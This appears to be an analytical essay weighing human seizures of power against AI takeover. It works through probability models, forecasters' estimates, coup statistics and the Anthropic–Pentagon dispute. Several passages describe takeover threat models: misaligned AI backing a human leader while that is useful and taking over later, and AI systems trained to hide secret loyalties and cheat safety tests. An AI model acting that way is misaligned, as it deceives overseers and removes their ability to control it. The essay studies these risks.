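Democracy usually stops small groups of extremists from committing atrocities, because it requires governments to have broad support. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what can happen without that check. It expects many of the people willing to seize power to have other bad traits. Even a ruler who began with good intentions would face no consequences for abandoning them when other people's interests became inconvenient.

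AI could also make a tyranny unusually hard to end. A regime that had automated its workers and soldiers could ignore strikes and uprisings, and AI systems could go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. A single world power would also have no rivals, which have helped bring down past regimes. Foreign armies conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that had different political and economic systems. Hadshar adds that even several powers might use AI to enforce a permanent deal dividing up the world's resources, if such binding agreements prove technically possible.

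She is sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, and thinks such a regime would be worth preventing even if it lasted only 10 or 100 years. That position is sensible, but it weakens the comparison with AI takeover for anyone concerned mainly with the distant future.

Lock-in would make either kind of takeover worse, so it is not a reason to worry about one more than the other. But it means a ruler's honest mistakes could do as much damage as cruelty. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* likewise treats early lock-in as a major obstacle to later generations creating a mostly great future. Forethought is unconvinced by the optimistic argument that people with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, and that much of their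 apparent disagreement is about facts.

### Moral diversity

If moral agreement is unlikely, it matters how many different outlooks have a share of power. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a draft paper in which the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that society gains when people care intensely about different things. They also think it is useful for some people to develop unusual moral visions because a few may turn out to be real advances, even though most will be mistaken.

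Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, published in April 2026, tries to quantify the benefit. It examines how many people should share power if the aim is a future close to the best possible one. Its main model has three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds, "rivals" want to use the same resources for something incompatible, and "easygoers" are content with a pleasant life in and around our own galaxy. If distant galaxies are auctioned, the easygoers hardly bid, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide nearly everything between them. The share of possible value that humanity achieves is then the number of bodhisattvas divided by the total number of bodhisattvas and rivals.

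Write *b* for the chance that any one powerholder is a bodhisattva, *r* for the chance that they are a rival, and *N* for the number of powerholders. The expected share is

*b* ÷ (*b* + *r*) × [1 − (1 − *b* − *r*)^*N*]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one bodhisattva or rival holds power, and the fraction in front is the share that bodhisattvas can then expect. Forethought's example sets both *b* and *r* at 1 in 10,000, which gives these results:

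| Number of powerholders | Expected share of possible value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

Adding people helps a lot at first, because each one is another chance of finding a bodhisattva. After that, adding more people makes the outcome more predictable but no better on average.

Forethought describes two other benefits of dividing power among more people. People who mainly want different things may all care slightly about some shared good, and a large enough group can agree to contribute to it together. If each person values the shared good at a thousandth of their own favourite project, the deal needs at least a thousand participants. Powerholders may also think more carefully about their values when equals argue with them, whereas a dictator may hear only from flatterers. Most of this second benefit comes from going from one powerholder to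 between ten and a hundred.

A larger group is also more likely to include someone who wants to destroy everything and is able to. Forethought thinks this risk is fairly unlikely to matter. After weighing it against the benefits of a larger group, Forethought estimates that the best size is roughly 10,000 to 1 million people. It suspects the true figure is higher because the models leave out unfairness and the bad character of people who seize power.

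The numbers are very rough. Forethought's estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from 1 in 4 people to 1 in 1 million. Forethought also assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do, though plotters from one company would probably be much more alike. Even so, the models give a reason to worry more about coups by tiny groups than about wealth slowly concentrating among a few million owners.

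How a human dictator compares with an AI one depends partly on how many people would use the universe well. If only 1 person in 10,000 would, a human dictator would probably waste nearly all of it, and a human takeover would be almost as bad as an AI takeover that left nothing of value. If 1 in 4 would, the human dictator looks much better. An AI dictator could also turn out to be deeply compassionate, which is roughly what Davidson hopes for if developers get its values mostly right.

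### Political equality

Every argument so far has judged a takeover by its consequences, but 80,000 Hours notes that some philosophical perspectives value justice and political empowerment in themselves. On such a view, a benevolent dictator who makes everybody rich still wrongs them by taking away their say in how they live. Davidson made a similar distinction on AXRP, saying that coups are bad both because they are unjust and because of how the country is governed afterwards.

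This clearly counts against human takeover, but its implications for AI takeover are less clear. Both kinds of takeover leave almost everyone powerless. Someone who cares most about equality between people might think human takeover is worse, since it sets one person above the rest, while AI takeover leaves all humans equally powerless. Someone who cares about people governing themselves would object to both. Neither view gives much reason to prefer an AI takeover that kills everyone.

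### How much the far future counts

In Forethought's diversity model, a ruler who gave every living person a wonderful life but ignored distant galaxies would achieve almost nothing. This is because the model assumes that value grows in proportion to the resources used well, and nearly all resources are far away. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, and their children and grandchildren, would consider the same ruler a great success.

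The ranking of the two outcomes can therefore depend on the weight given to the far future. Suppose, for illustration, that human takeover destroys 20% of the value of the next century and 95% of the value of everything after it. Suppose also that AI takeover destroys 60% of the next century's value, because it may well kill everyone, but only 85% of the later value, because Davidson is right that AI systems would have fairly good goals.

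| Weight on the far future | Loss from human takeover | Loss from AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.85 |

With no weight on the far future, AI takeover is three times as bad as human takeover. The two are equally bad at a weight of 80%, and above that human takeover is worse. Different numbers would change the weight at which they are equal, or make one outcome worse at every weight. For example, someone who expects AI systems to have worthless goals will think AI takeover is worse at any weight, unless they also expect the human ruler to be a torturer.

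Giving the far future a lot of weight also makes the two losses closer in size in this example. Forethought's *Better Futures* helps explain why that might be true more generally. It argues that humanity has more to gain from improving the future we get if we survive than from making survival more likely. If the future would probably fall far short of its potential anyway, keeping humans alive under a bad ruler preserves less value than it first appears to.

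### How settled these views are

Few of the people making these arguments are very confident in them. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar says she is moved most by a mixture of common sense ("sounds bad!") and an aesthetic dislike of a universe with one dominant actor. She calls this "very woolly". She describes the more elaborate arguments on both sides as "galaxy-brained", including the claims that a dictator would reflect and end up doing good, and that a dictator might be too eccentric or incurious to do so.

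The 80,000 Hours article puts a fair bit of weight on the same intuition and calls the more specific arguments "more brittle". In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Hadshar writes that human power concentration does not seem obviously better than AI power concentration, and invites anyone with a strong preference to argue for it.

An intuition that most people share is some evidence, and it may be more reliable than a long chain of speculation about distant galaxies. But it is much better evidence that a human takeover would be terrible than it is for any estimate of how many times worse one outcome would be than the other.

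On AXRP, Davidson ranked coups below AI takeover in importance, and above it only after accounting for neglectedness. Importance also depends on how likely each outcome is, so his view of which would be worse does not by itself determine his ranking. Hadshar went further in the interview, saying that power concentration could be a hundredth as important as preventing extinction and still be competitive as a priority, because so few people work on it.

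### The pre-emption objection

Arguments of that kind assume that preventing a human takeover does at least some good. A LessWrong commenter challenged this assumption after Davidson wrote that coups would deserve attention even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. The commenter argued that much of the danger from AI comes from companies and countries racing one another and neglecting safety, and that someone who seized control of everything would end the race. If that person's rule would destroy a tenth of the future's value, and the chance of losing nearly all of that value to AI is more than a tenth, the coup might leave humanity better off, and preventing it would do harm.

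Neglectedness is no answer to this, since it makes each extra person's effect larger whether that effect is good or bad.

Some simple algebra shows when the objection holds. Let AI takeover cost 1 and human takeover cost *h*. Let *p* be the chance of an AI takeover if there is no coup, and *q* the chance of one after a coup. Without a coup, the expected loss is *p*. After a coup, there is a chance *q* of losing 1 and a chance 1 − *q* of losing *h*, which adds up to *h* + (1 − *h*)*q*. Preventing the coup therefore gains

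*h* + (1 − *h*)*q* − *p*

and does harm whenever *p* is greater than *h* + (1 − *h*)*q*. Three cases show how much the answer can vary:

| Cost of human takeover (*h*) | Chance of AI takeover without a coup (*p*) | Chance of AI takeover after a coup (*q*) | Gain from preventing the coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | +0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.30 |

The top row is the commenter's case, in which the coup removes all danger from AI. In the middle row, the coup reduces the danger only from 20% to 15%, which is too little to make up for the harm the dictator does. With these values of *h* and *p*, the coup breaks even when *q* is about 11%, so it would have to cut the risk nearly in half to do more good than harm. In the bottom row, human takeover is half as bad as AI takeover, and preventing human takeover is clearly right even if the takeover would have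 made AI perfectly safe.

The objection is therefore persuasive only to people who think human takeover is much less bad than AI takeover. For anyone who agrees with Davidson that it may be equally bad or worse, *h* is at least 1, and no values of *p* and *q* can make a coup worthwhile. Anyone planning a coup could also use the objection to justify it, and would probably believe that *h* was close to zero in their own case.

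### Would a coup make AI safer?

Finnveden, who wrote the report on coups with Davidson and Hadshar, agreed that AI takeover would probably be much less likely after a successful coup. But he thought takeover would have been unlikely in those cases even without the coup. A plotter has to rely on AI systems to seize power and cannot easily use people to monitor them, since most people would oppose the plot. Misaligned systems would have an excellent opportunity to keep the power for themselves, so systems that hand it to the plotter are probably aligned.

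The *p* in the formula should therefore be the chance of AI takeover in situations where a coup would otherwise have succeeded, which may be well below the overall chance of takeover. If *p* is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the top row of the table changes from a loss of 0.10 to a gain of 0.05.

Another participant was less sure that a successful coup would be such strong evidence that the AI systems were aligned. Misaligned systems might support a human leader while doing so was useful and take over later, a possibility that Forethought's report on coups raises. The participant added that a world that failed to prevent a coup, which almost nobody wants, had probably also neglected basic precautions against misaligned AI.

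These points suggest that *p* and *q* might both be high. The gain from preventing the coup can also be written as *h*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*), because the coup does good only to the extent that *q* is lower than *p*. If *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.35, preventing the coup gains 0.015 even when *h* is only 0.1. A takeover by a leader who was only a temporary front for AI systems would count towards *q*, whatever people called it.

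A coup in one country also might not end the race between countries. Finnveden expected that a country with a large lead would soon be able to end the international race, but conceded that this would not work if the race was close. So the coups most likely to reduce the danger from AI are also the most likely to put one person in charge of the whole world.

80,000 Hours extends the objection to other dangers. If one country held all the power, there would be no great-power wars, and if only one group had dangerous technology, fewer people could misuse it. But it points out that regulation, international agreements and better safety research could reduce the same risks without a dictator, and that the struggle for dominance might make everyone more reckless. It considers the net effect on other AI risks unclear.

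### Effects of particular measures

The formula describes what happens if somebody stops a coup and changes nothing else. Davidson replied that work against coups usually does change other things, mostly for the better. Everyone in a race has more reason to hurry if the winner might gain personal rule and the losers might be dominated. Misaligned AI could also turn people against each other by offering the ambitious more power in exchange for influence. And someone attempting a coup would probably make AI takeover much more likely, for example by training systems to hide their loyalties and cheat safety tests. Even a failed attempt could do this damage, and it would leave no stable ruler to end the race.

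Finnveden concluded, more cautiously, that anyone who thinks human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover has to look carefully at how each measure affects the risk of AI takeover, because the effects will differ a lot. Some measures, like audits for hidden goals, should reduce both risks, but others could reduce one and increase the other.

Even a small side effect can determine whether a measure against coups does more good than harm. In the top row of the table, preventing a coup loses 0.10, so a programme of audits that makes a coup one percentage point less likely has an expected loss of 0.001. If the same audits also reduce the overall chance of AI takeover by more than a tenth of a percentage point, the benefit outweighs that loss, and people who disagree about most other questions can easily support them.

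Merging all of a country's AI development into one project is a harder case. Davidson guessed that it would make human takeover more likely and AI takeover less likely. Suppose it raised the chance of human takeover by ten percentage points and lowered the chance of AI takeover by five. If human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover (*h* = 0.1), the merger would reduce the expected loss by 0.04. If the two are equally bad (*h* = 1), it would increase the loss by 0.05. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore disagree about the merger if only one of them thinks a human dictator would be much less bad than a misaligned AI.

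## Elicited probabilities: how likely each outcome is

The probabilities in the last few examples were invented. Several people who work on these dangers have published their own estimates, most of them in the autumn of 2026. These are elicited probabilities, which means they are judgements that people gave when asked or volunteered. Nobody can calculate the chance of either outcome from past frequencies, because neither has ever happened.

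### The 23% estimate

The most detailed figures for concentrated power are in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026), which appeared in Forethought's newsletter on 16 November. Torges estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. A group counts as being in control if it can choose civilisation's long-run direction and nobody can remove it, or if its members set the goals of the AI systems that run everything and then step back.

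The 23% figure excludes cases where power concentrates without anyone deliberately seizing it, such as the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Some cases are hard to classify. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines voters who grow rich and elect whoever offers them the most, while a few oligarchs quietly decide foreign policy and investment. This scenario would count toward the 23% only if the oligarchs had planned it.

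Torges gave each route to power a probability range, using gut estimates and a simple quantitative model. The model's inputs were also gut estimates, but of narrower questions. As with the three criteria, breaking a judgement into parts adds no evidence. The result is also sensitive to differences that few people can judge, such as between a 50% and a 60% chance. If a route needs five things to go the plotter's way, it succeeds about 3% of the time if each has a 50% chance, and about 8% if each has a 60% chance.

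The total is the sum of the midpoints of the ranges. One range runs from 2% to 10%, so it adds 6 percentage points. That is too high if the lower half of the range is more plausible than the upper half, and Torges accepts that the total could reasonably be a few points lower. Including less likely routes might instead raise the total to about 25%.

Torges puts the chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough of an edge to dominate all the others, at about 70%. It affects nearly every route, because seizing a country does not by itself give someone control of the future. The 23% total already includes this estimate. Someone who thought the chance was only 35% would have to cut the total roughly in half.

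### The main routes

Most of the 23% involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, the leader of an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Such a leader already faces few checks, controls the army, and could fairly easily take control of domestic AI. The leader might steal trained models and research secrets, sabotage competitors, find a different technical approach, or invest more than democracies would. The main obstacle is that autocracies are behind in most respects, and the countries ahead of them can respond with export controls, better security and investment of their own. Torges gives this route 2–10%, and thinks autocracies would do better if superintelligence took a long time to arrive, because industrial capacity and high savings would then matter more.

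Theft may be easier than that obstacle suggests. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the leading companies' security is too weak to stop it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to both OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of their work on algorithms. He thought fixing this would take months, possibly up to a year.

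An autocrat who wins the race in this way doesn't need a coup. This route accounts for 6 percentage points, about a quarter of the 23%, and most of the measures Davidson and his co-authors have in mind would do little about it. For example, training military AI to refuse a president's unlawful orders doesn't help against a foreign leader whose own army already obeys. Anyone who uses the 23% to argue for work on coups should therefore subtract these 6 points first.

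The other large route is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company, who together would control the armed forces and the models. The alliance also removes the most obvious safeguard against the company, since the person who would normally order the government to step in is part of the plot. They would still have to get past courts, legislators, soldiers and the company's own staff.

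Torges adds a route missing from the earlier reports, a deal in which the leaders of the most powerful states divide control among themselves. It is the only route that doesn't depend on a single country pulling ahead. The limit of 25 people applies to all the partners together, so a deal between two large ruling groups might not count.

### Why companies come lower

Routes in which an AI company's leader acts without a head of government add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. Torges's main reason for not putting this higher is that the company's own government can notice the company's growing power and intervene. A company's data centres are on some state's territory and use that state's electricity grid, and the company's staff can be arrested.

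Both halves of that argument could fail. A government may not notice a secret loyalty in a model it has bought. It may also come to depend on a company so much that it could only restrain the company by using that company's AI. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that armies will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against other people's AI, until every country's military relies on it completely.

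Cotra also notes that the top companies are now within a few months of one another. Governments can therefore turn to a rival supplier, but this would help much less if AI sped up AI research so much that a lead of a few months became decisive. The 8% seems reasonable if governments keep several suppliers and can inspect what they buy, but too low if they do neither.

### From conditional to unconditional

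Torges assumes that superintelligence arrives by the end of the century and that developers solve alignment in time, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The 23% is the chance of a small group taking control if both assumptions hold. It is not directly comparable to an overall estimate of the chance of AI takeover, which accounts for the possibility that superintelligence never arrives or that alignment fails.

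To convert it, multiply by the chance that the assumptions hold. With an invented 80% chance of superintelligence this century, and an invented 70% chance that alignment is solved if it comes,

0.23 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.13

or 13%. (The 0.7 here is unrelated to the 70% chance of one country becoming dominant, which is already inside the 0.23.)

The 13% figure is a minimum, because a small group might also take control in a world where alignment was not fully solved. If misaligned superintelligence took over only half the time, there would be a 12% chance of a world with misaligned systems and no AI takeover. If small groups seized control in 23% of those worlds too, the total would rise from 13% to about 16%.

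The same inputs put the probability of AI takeover at 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 12%. The estimates for the two risks are almost equal only because of the number chosen for alignment.

| Chance that alignment is solved | Small group in control, alignment solved | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 4% |
| 70% | 13% | 12% |
| 50% | 9% | 20% |
| 30% | 6% | 28% |

The two columns are equal when the chance of solving alignment is about 68%. People who think the chance is higher should therefore worry more about human rulers than about AI, and vice versa. Much of the disagreement over which risk is more likely may come from disagreement about how hard alignment is.

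The table also implies that raising the chance of solving alignment by ten percentage points makes AI takeover 4 points less likely but control by a small group about 2 points more likely. The second risk rises because people plotting to seize power need an AI that reliably does what its controller intends. On these numbers, alignment work is still worth doing unless control by a small group is more than twice as bad as AI takeover. But it does less good than the fall in AI takeover risk alone would suggest.

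The 23% assumes that alignment has been solved, so it excludes cases where a leader seizes power with AI that is secretly misaligned, which avoids counting those cases twice.

### Estimates of AI takeover and extinction

Christiano gave two estimates of the probability of AI takeover within about a week of each other. In one, from lectures in Toronto reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said that a takeover in the next three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the real probability was lower, because governments might slow development. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in control, and that anybody who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require it.

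When Patel (2026) asked about the coming year in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said the risk was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

These answers are consistent with each other. A steady risk of 21% a year adds up to about 50% over three years, and Christiano expected much of the danger to come after the first year. At full speed, the year's risk is over 10% and the chance of superintelligence is a third. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that he thinks superintelligence arriving that soon would lead to a takeover more than 30% of the time.

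In September, after a colleague resigned over the danger from AI, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that people at the company believed AI could kill all humans. He thought the probability of this was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026).

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, lectures | About 50% | AI systems in charge, and people unable to stop them | Three years | Development as fast as possible |
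| Christiano, interview | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year | None stated |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills everyone | Ten years | None stated |
| Torges | About 23% | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence by 2100 | Superintelligence arrives and alignment is solved |

Hubinger sounds much less worried than Christiano but may not be. If one AI takeover in five ended in extinction, a 50% chance of takeover would mean a 10% chance of extinction. The two might also disagree, but we can't tell from the published figures whether they do.

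Combining one person's number with another's is risky for a similar reason. In the worked example, the probability that superintelligence arrives and is aligned is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. That is incompatible with Christiano's 50% chance of AI takeover, because the two add up to 106%. A 50% chance of takeover leaves at most 50% for aligned superintelligence, which reduces the 23% to 11.5% or less. Christiano's figure applies only to development at full speed, so someone who expects a slowdown can accept it and still give aligned superintelligence a higher probability.

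Other researchers' estimates vary widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher for an AI "catastrophe", a term broad enough to cover almost every outcome in the table. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that many serious researchers give far lower odds than Hubinger.

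### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to publishing such figures because the public takes "10%" from somebody with Hubinger's job title as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. That is true, and it applies equally to the 23%. But describing the risk in words would not have informed listeners better. Christiano began his lectures by calling the risk "high", which could have meant 5% or 80%, and people learned what he believed only when he compared it to a coin flip.

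A rough number may also be enough for some decisions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety without knowing how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save over eight million lives in expectation. That argument works whether the starting risk is 2% or 40%. Choosing between two risks is harder because their relative size matters.

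Surveying more people does not necessarily make the estimates more reliable. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because AI has changed so much, but it shows how much the wording of a question can matter. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents gave a median of 10% for the same outcome caused by an inability to control AI, even though this is a special case of the first outcome and so cannot be more likely.

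In the same survey, 73% of respondents thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. This figure measures concern about something that already happens to some degree. It can't be converted into a probability that 25 people will run the world, so the survey can't be used to compare the two dangers.

Waiting to see what happens will not quickly show which forecasters are good either. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of AI takeover in the next year, another gives 1%, and no takeover happens. The first gave that outcome a 90% probability and the second gave it 99%, so the result favours the second by only 1.1 to 1. If a takeover does happen, there may be nobody left to check the forecasts. Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence is easier to test, if people can agree on what counts as superintelligence.

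Forecasts of AI progress can be checked against results. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, have underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests. Scores can also jump with little warning. When the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of them. A month later, OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved about 25%.

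This is good evidence about the speed of AI progress, but much weaker evidence about the other inputs to these estimates. Anyone whose low estimate of either risk depended on slow progress should raise it, and an 80% chance of superintelligence this century now looks cautious. But we can't infer from how fast models will improve at mathematics whether they will seek power, or whether generals will obey a president who has them. Christiano's own alarm is partly based on the same kind of evidence. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

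Faster progress probably also shifts the balance between the two risks. It leaves less time to solve alignment, which moves an estimate down the table towards AI takeover, and less time for autocracies to catch up. But governments would also have less time to learn how to supervise AI companies, so the 8% might need to rise.

The forecasters are also few and closely connected. Torges takes many of the mechanisms from Forethought's report on coups and from Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours, so the 23% is not independent of Davidson's and Hadshar's views. It is also one person's estimate, and there are no comparable figures from a sceptic. Christiano and Hubinger have both worked on alignment for a long time, and people are more likely to spend their careers on a problem they expect to be serious. They may know the most about the subject, but their views may still not represent informed opinion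 as a whole.

Taken together, the estimates give little support for the view that one of these risks is a hundred times as likely as the other, but they cannot establish a smaller difference. In the table of invented inputs, changing only the chance of solving alignment shifts the result from human takeover being four times as likely as AI takeover to AI takeover being five times as likely as human takeover. Both ratios count as a close call on the 80,000 Hours scale.

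## Observation: what history and current events show about each risk

The forecasts of takeover by humans and by AI come from a small group of people who share many arguments. Past seizures of power provide more independent evidence, and political scientists have been counting them for decades.

### Coups since 1945

Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) counted 457 coup attempts worldwide, of which 227, or just under half, succeeded. The University of Illinois Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* covers 1945 to early 2026 and lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% excluding conspiracies and 41% including them.

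Those rates cover only people who chose their moment and thought they had a good chance, so they are less alarming than they look. Most people who would like to overthrow a government never try, and nobody can count the plots that were dropped.

Africa and the Americas account for about two-thirds of the coup attempts that Powell and Thyne counted, and Europe for only 2.6%, or about 12 attempts in 61 years. One of those, in Portugal in 1974, overthrew a dictatorship. Forethought accepts that coups have been rare in stable democracies and tend to happen in countries that mix democracy with autocracy.

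Even a record with no successful coups is consistent with some risk of one. Suppose 25 mature democracies had each gone 60 years without a successful coup, for a total of 1,500 country-years. As a rule of thumb, when an event has never happened, dividing 3 by the number of observations gives the upper limit on its rate with 95% confidence. Here the limit is 0.2% a year for each country, or about 2% a decade.

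Past stability may also be less reassuring when conditions change quickly. *What Predicts a Coup*, which covers 150 countries over four decades, found that rapid political and economic shifts predict coups more reliably than long-run conditions do. It is a project by master's students at the London School of Economics, and few of its coups can have been in rich democracies, but a sudden loss of jobs and tax revenue to AI would be a shift of that kind.

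These datasets also use a narrow definition. Powell and Thyne count only illegal, open attempts by soldiers or others within the state to unseat the sitting executive. That excludes an elected leader who dismantles the checks on their own office, and probably a chief executive who plots from inside an AI company. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, a much shorter time than lock-in would require.

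### Erosion, and how rulers fall

Democracies can also erode without a coup. An elected leader might fill the civil service with loyalists, weaken the courts and harass opponents, with each step legal or nearly so. This kind of erosion is harder to count than coups because it has no clear starting date and people disagree about which steps qualify. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a manuscript on irregular changes of power, compares coups with "autocoups", in which a sitting leader breaks the rules to stay in office. It attributes researchers' focus on coups to how frequent and visible they are. So the route with the best data is not necessarily the most likely one for a modern democracy.

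Some restraints on elected leaders have never depended on anyone refusing to obey. Forethought mentions George Washington's decision not to seek a third term and the US Senate's filibuster, which has survived although a simple majority could abolish it. AI would not remove these restraints, but a leader who wanted to could ignore them.

The same manuscript gives figures on how rulers lose power. In Archigos, a dataset of political leaders, coups account for more than half of the roughly 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015. Powell and Thyne's data, updated to 2024, contain 245 removals by coup since 1950. The nine extra years can't explain a gap that large, so the two datasets must define coups differently. Both counts include elected leaders as well as dictators and leave out rulers who died in office or left office according to the rules, so they don't show how a typical dictatorship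 ends. They do suggest that rulers who lose power irregularly are most often removed by insiders.

### What automation would change

An automated state would have far fewer insiders. That should make it easier to take and keep power, so historical rates may understate the future risk of both.

Forethought gives several examples of people refusing to take part in wrongdoing. Soldiers often decline to help with coups, and whistleblowers make it harder for companies to misbehave unnoticed. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals caused an uproar, and Nixon resigned the following August. An obedient AI system in the attorney general's place would have dismissed the prosecutor without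 causing that uproar.

Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough to carry out a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. Automation might reduce the number of human supporters needed to zero, and might also remove the soldiers who would have intervened.

However, a well-designed military AI might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript, in which case the historical rates would be too high. Nobody knows whether armies will buy systems that refuse illegal orders or systems that obey them.

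The historical rates still seem the best place to start, because armies and ministries are mostly made up of people today and will automate gradually. Someone who thinks automation would make a coup ten times as likely can multiply the 0.2% from the earlier example by ten, which gives 2% a year, or about 18% a decade. The multiplier is a guess, but it is easier to challenge on its own than in an estimate with no base rate, where it is mixed in with several other guesses.

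### Could a company overpower a state?

Coup data are of little use for assessing the risk from companies. The nearest precedent is perhaps the East India Company, which ruled much of India with its own army until the British government took over in 1858. But it had the backing of a powerful state and fought far from home, so it is a poor model for a company trying to overpower its own government.

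Cotra argued in June 2026 that a leading AI company might be able to seize power, because armies will come to depend on AI and a short lead could become decisive once AI speeds up AI research. Software developers already need AI to fix flaws as fast as other people's AI finds them. If neither human institutions nor rival systems could resist the leader's AI, people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". (Claude is Anthropic's model.) The company could then exploit secret loyalties built into its AI, or its exclusive access to its best systems.

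Some invented numbers show how such a lead could grow. If some measure of ability doubles every four months, a company with a three-month lead has about 1.7 times its rival's ability. If AI makes research ten times faster, ability doubles seven and a half times in those three months, and the leader has about 180 times its rival's ability.

Competition between companies is so far the main evidence against this. The close race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had lasted about two years when Cotra wrote. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tied on its index of benchmarks. But OpenAI's model scored 17 points lower on tasks from Epoch's own work, so how close the race looks depends on the test. Outsiders can also usually compare only the models that companies release.

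A rival three months behind also speeds up when it reaches the same stage, so in the example it would have the leader's current abilities three months later. The leader would need to do something irreversible in that time. Three months might be enough to break into a rival's computers and sabotage its work, but it seems short for building an arsenal, even with superhuman engineers, because it takes time to build factories and obtain materials. Close competition therefore makes Cotra's scenario less likely but doesn't rule it out.

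Keeping several companies evenly matched is also hard, and Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. A reader separately objected that governments would probably take over AI companies, partly or fully, before any company could overpower them. The president's staff might then decide what the most capable systems were loyal to.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested how far a company can refuse its own government. The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that AI suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's chief executive refused two uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). One was mass surveillance of Americans. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI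 could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. The other was fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said current models were too unreliable for these, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not be trusted to exercise the judgement that professional troops show every day.

The department's chief spokesman replied that it had no interest in either use, but that suppliers should not restrict lawful purposes because doing so could put military operations at risk (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

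The punishment was severe. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

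The courts then disagreed. In August the California court called the government's evidence "slim" and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington sided 2–1 with the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

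So far the dispute is better evidence of state power than of company power. The government cut off Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies, within days, and Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business. That supports the argument that company coups are less likely because a government can act against a company it distrusts. But Anthropic was refusing to supply two things that would help a head of state rule without the public's consent. If the government can make suppliers provide them, human refusal becomes a weaker check well before any army is automated.

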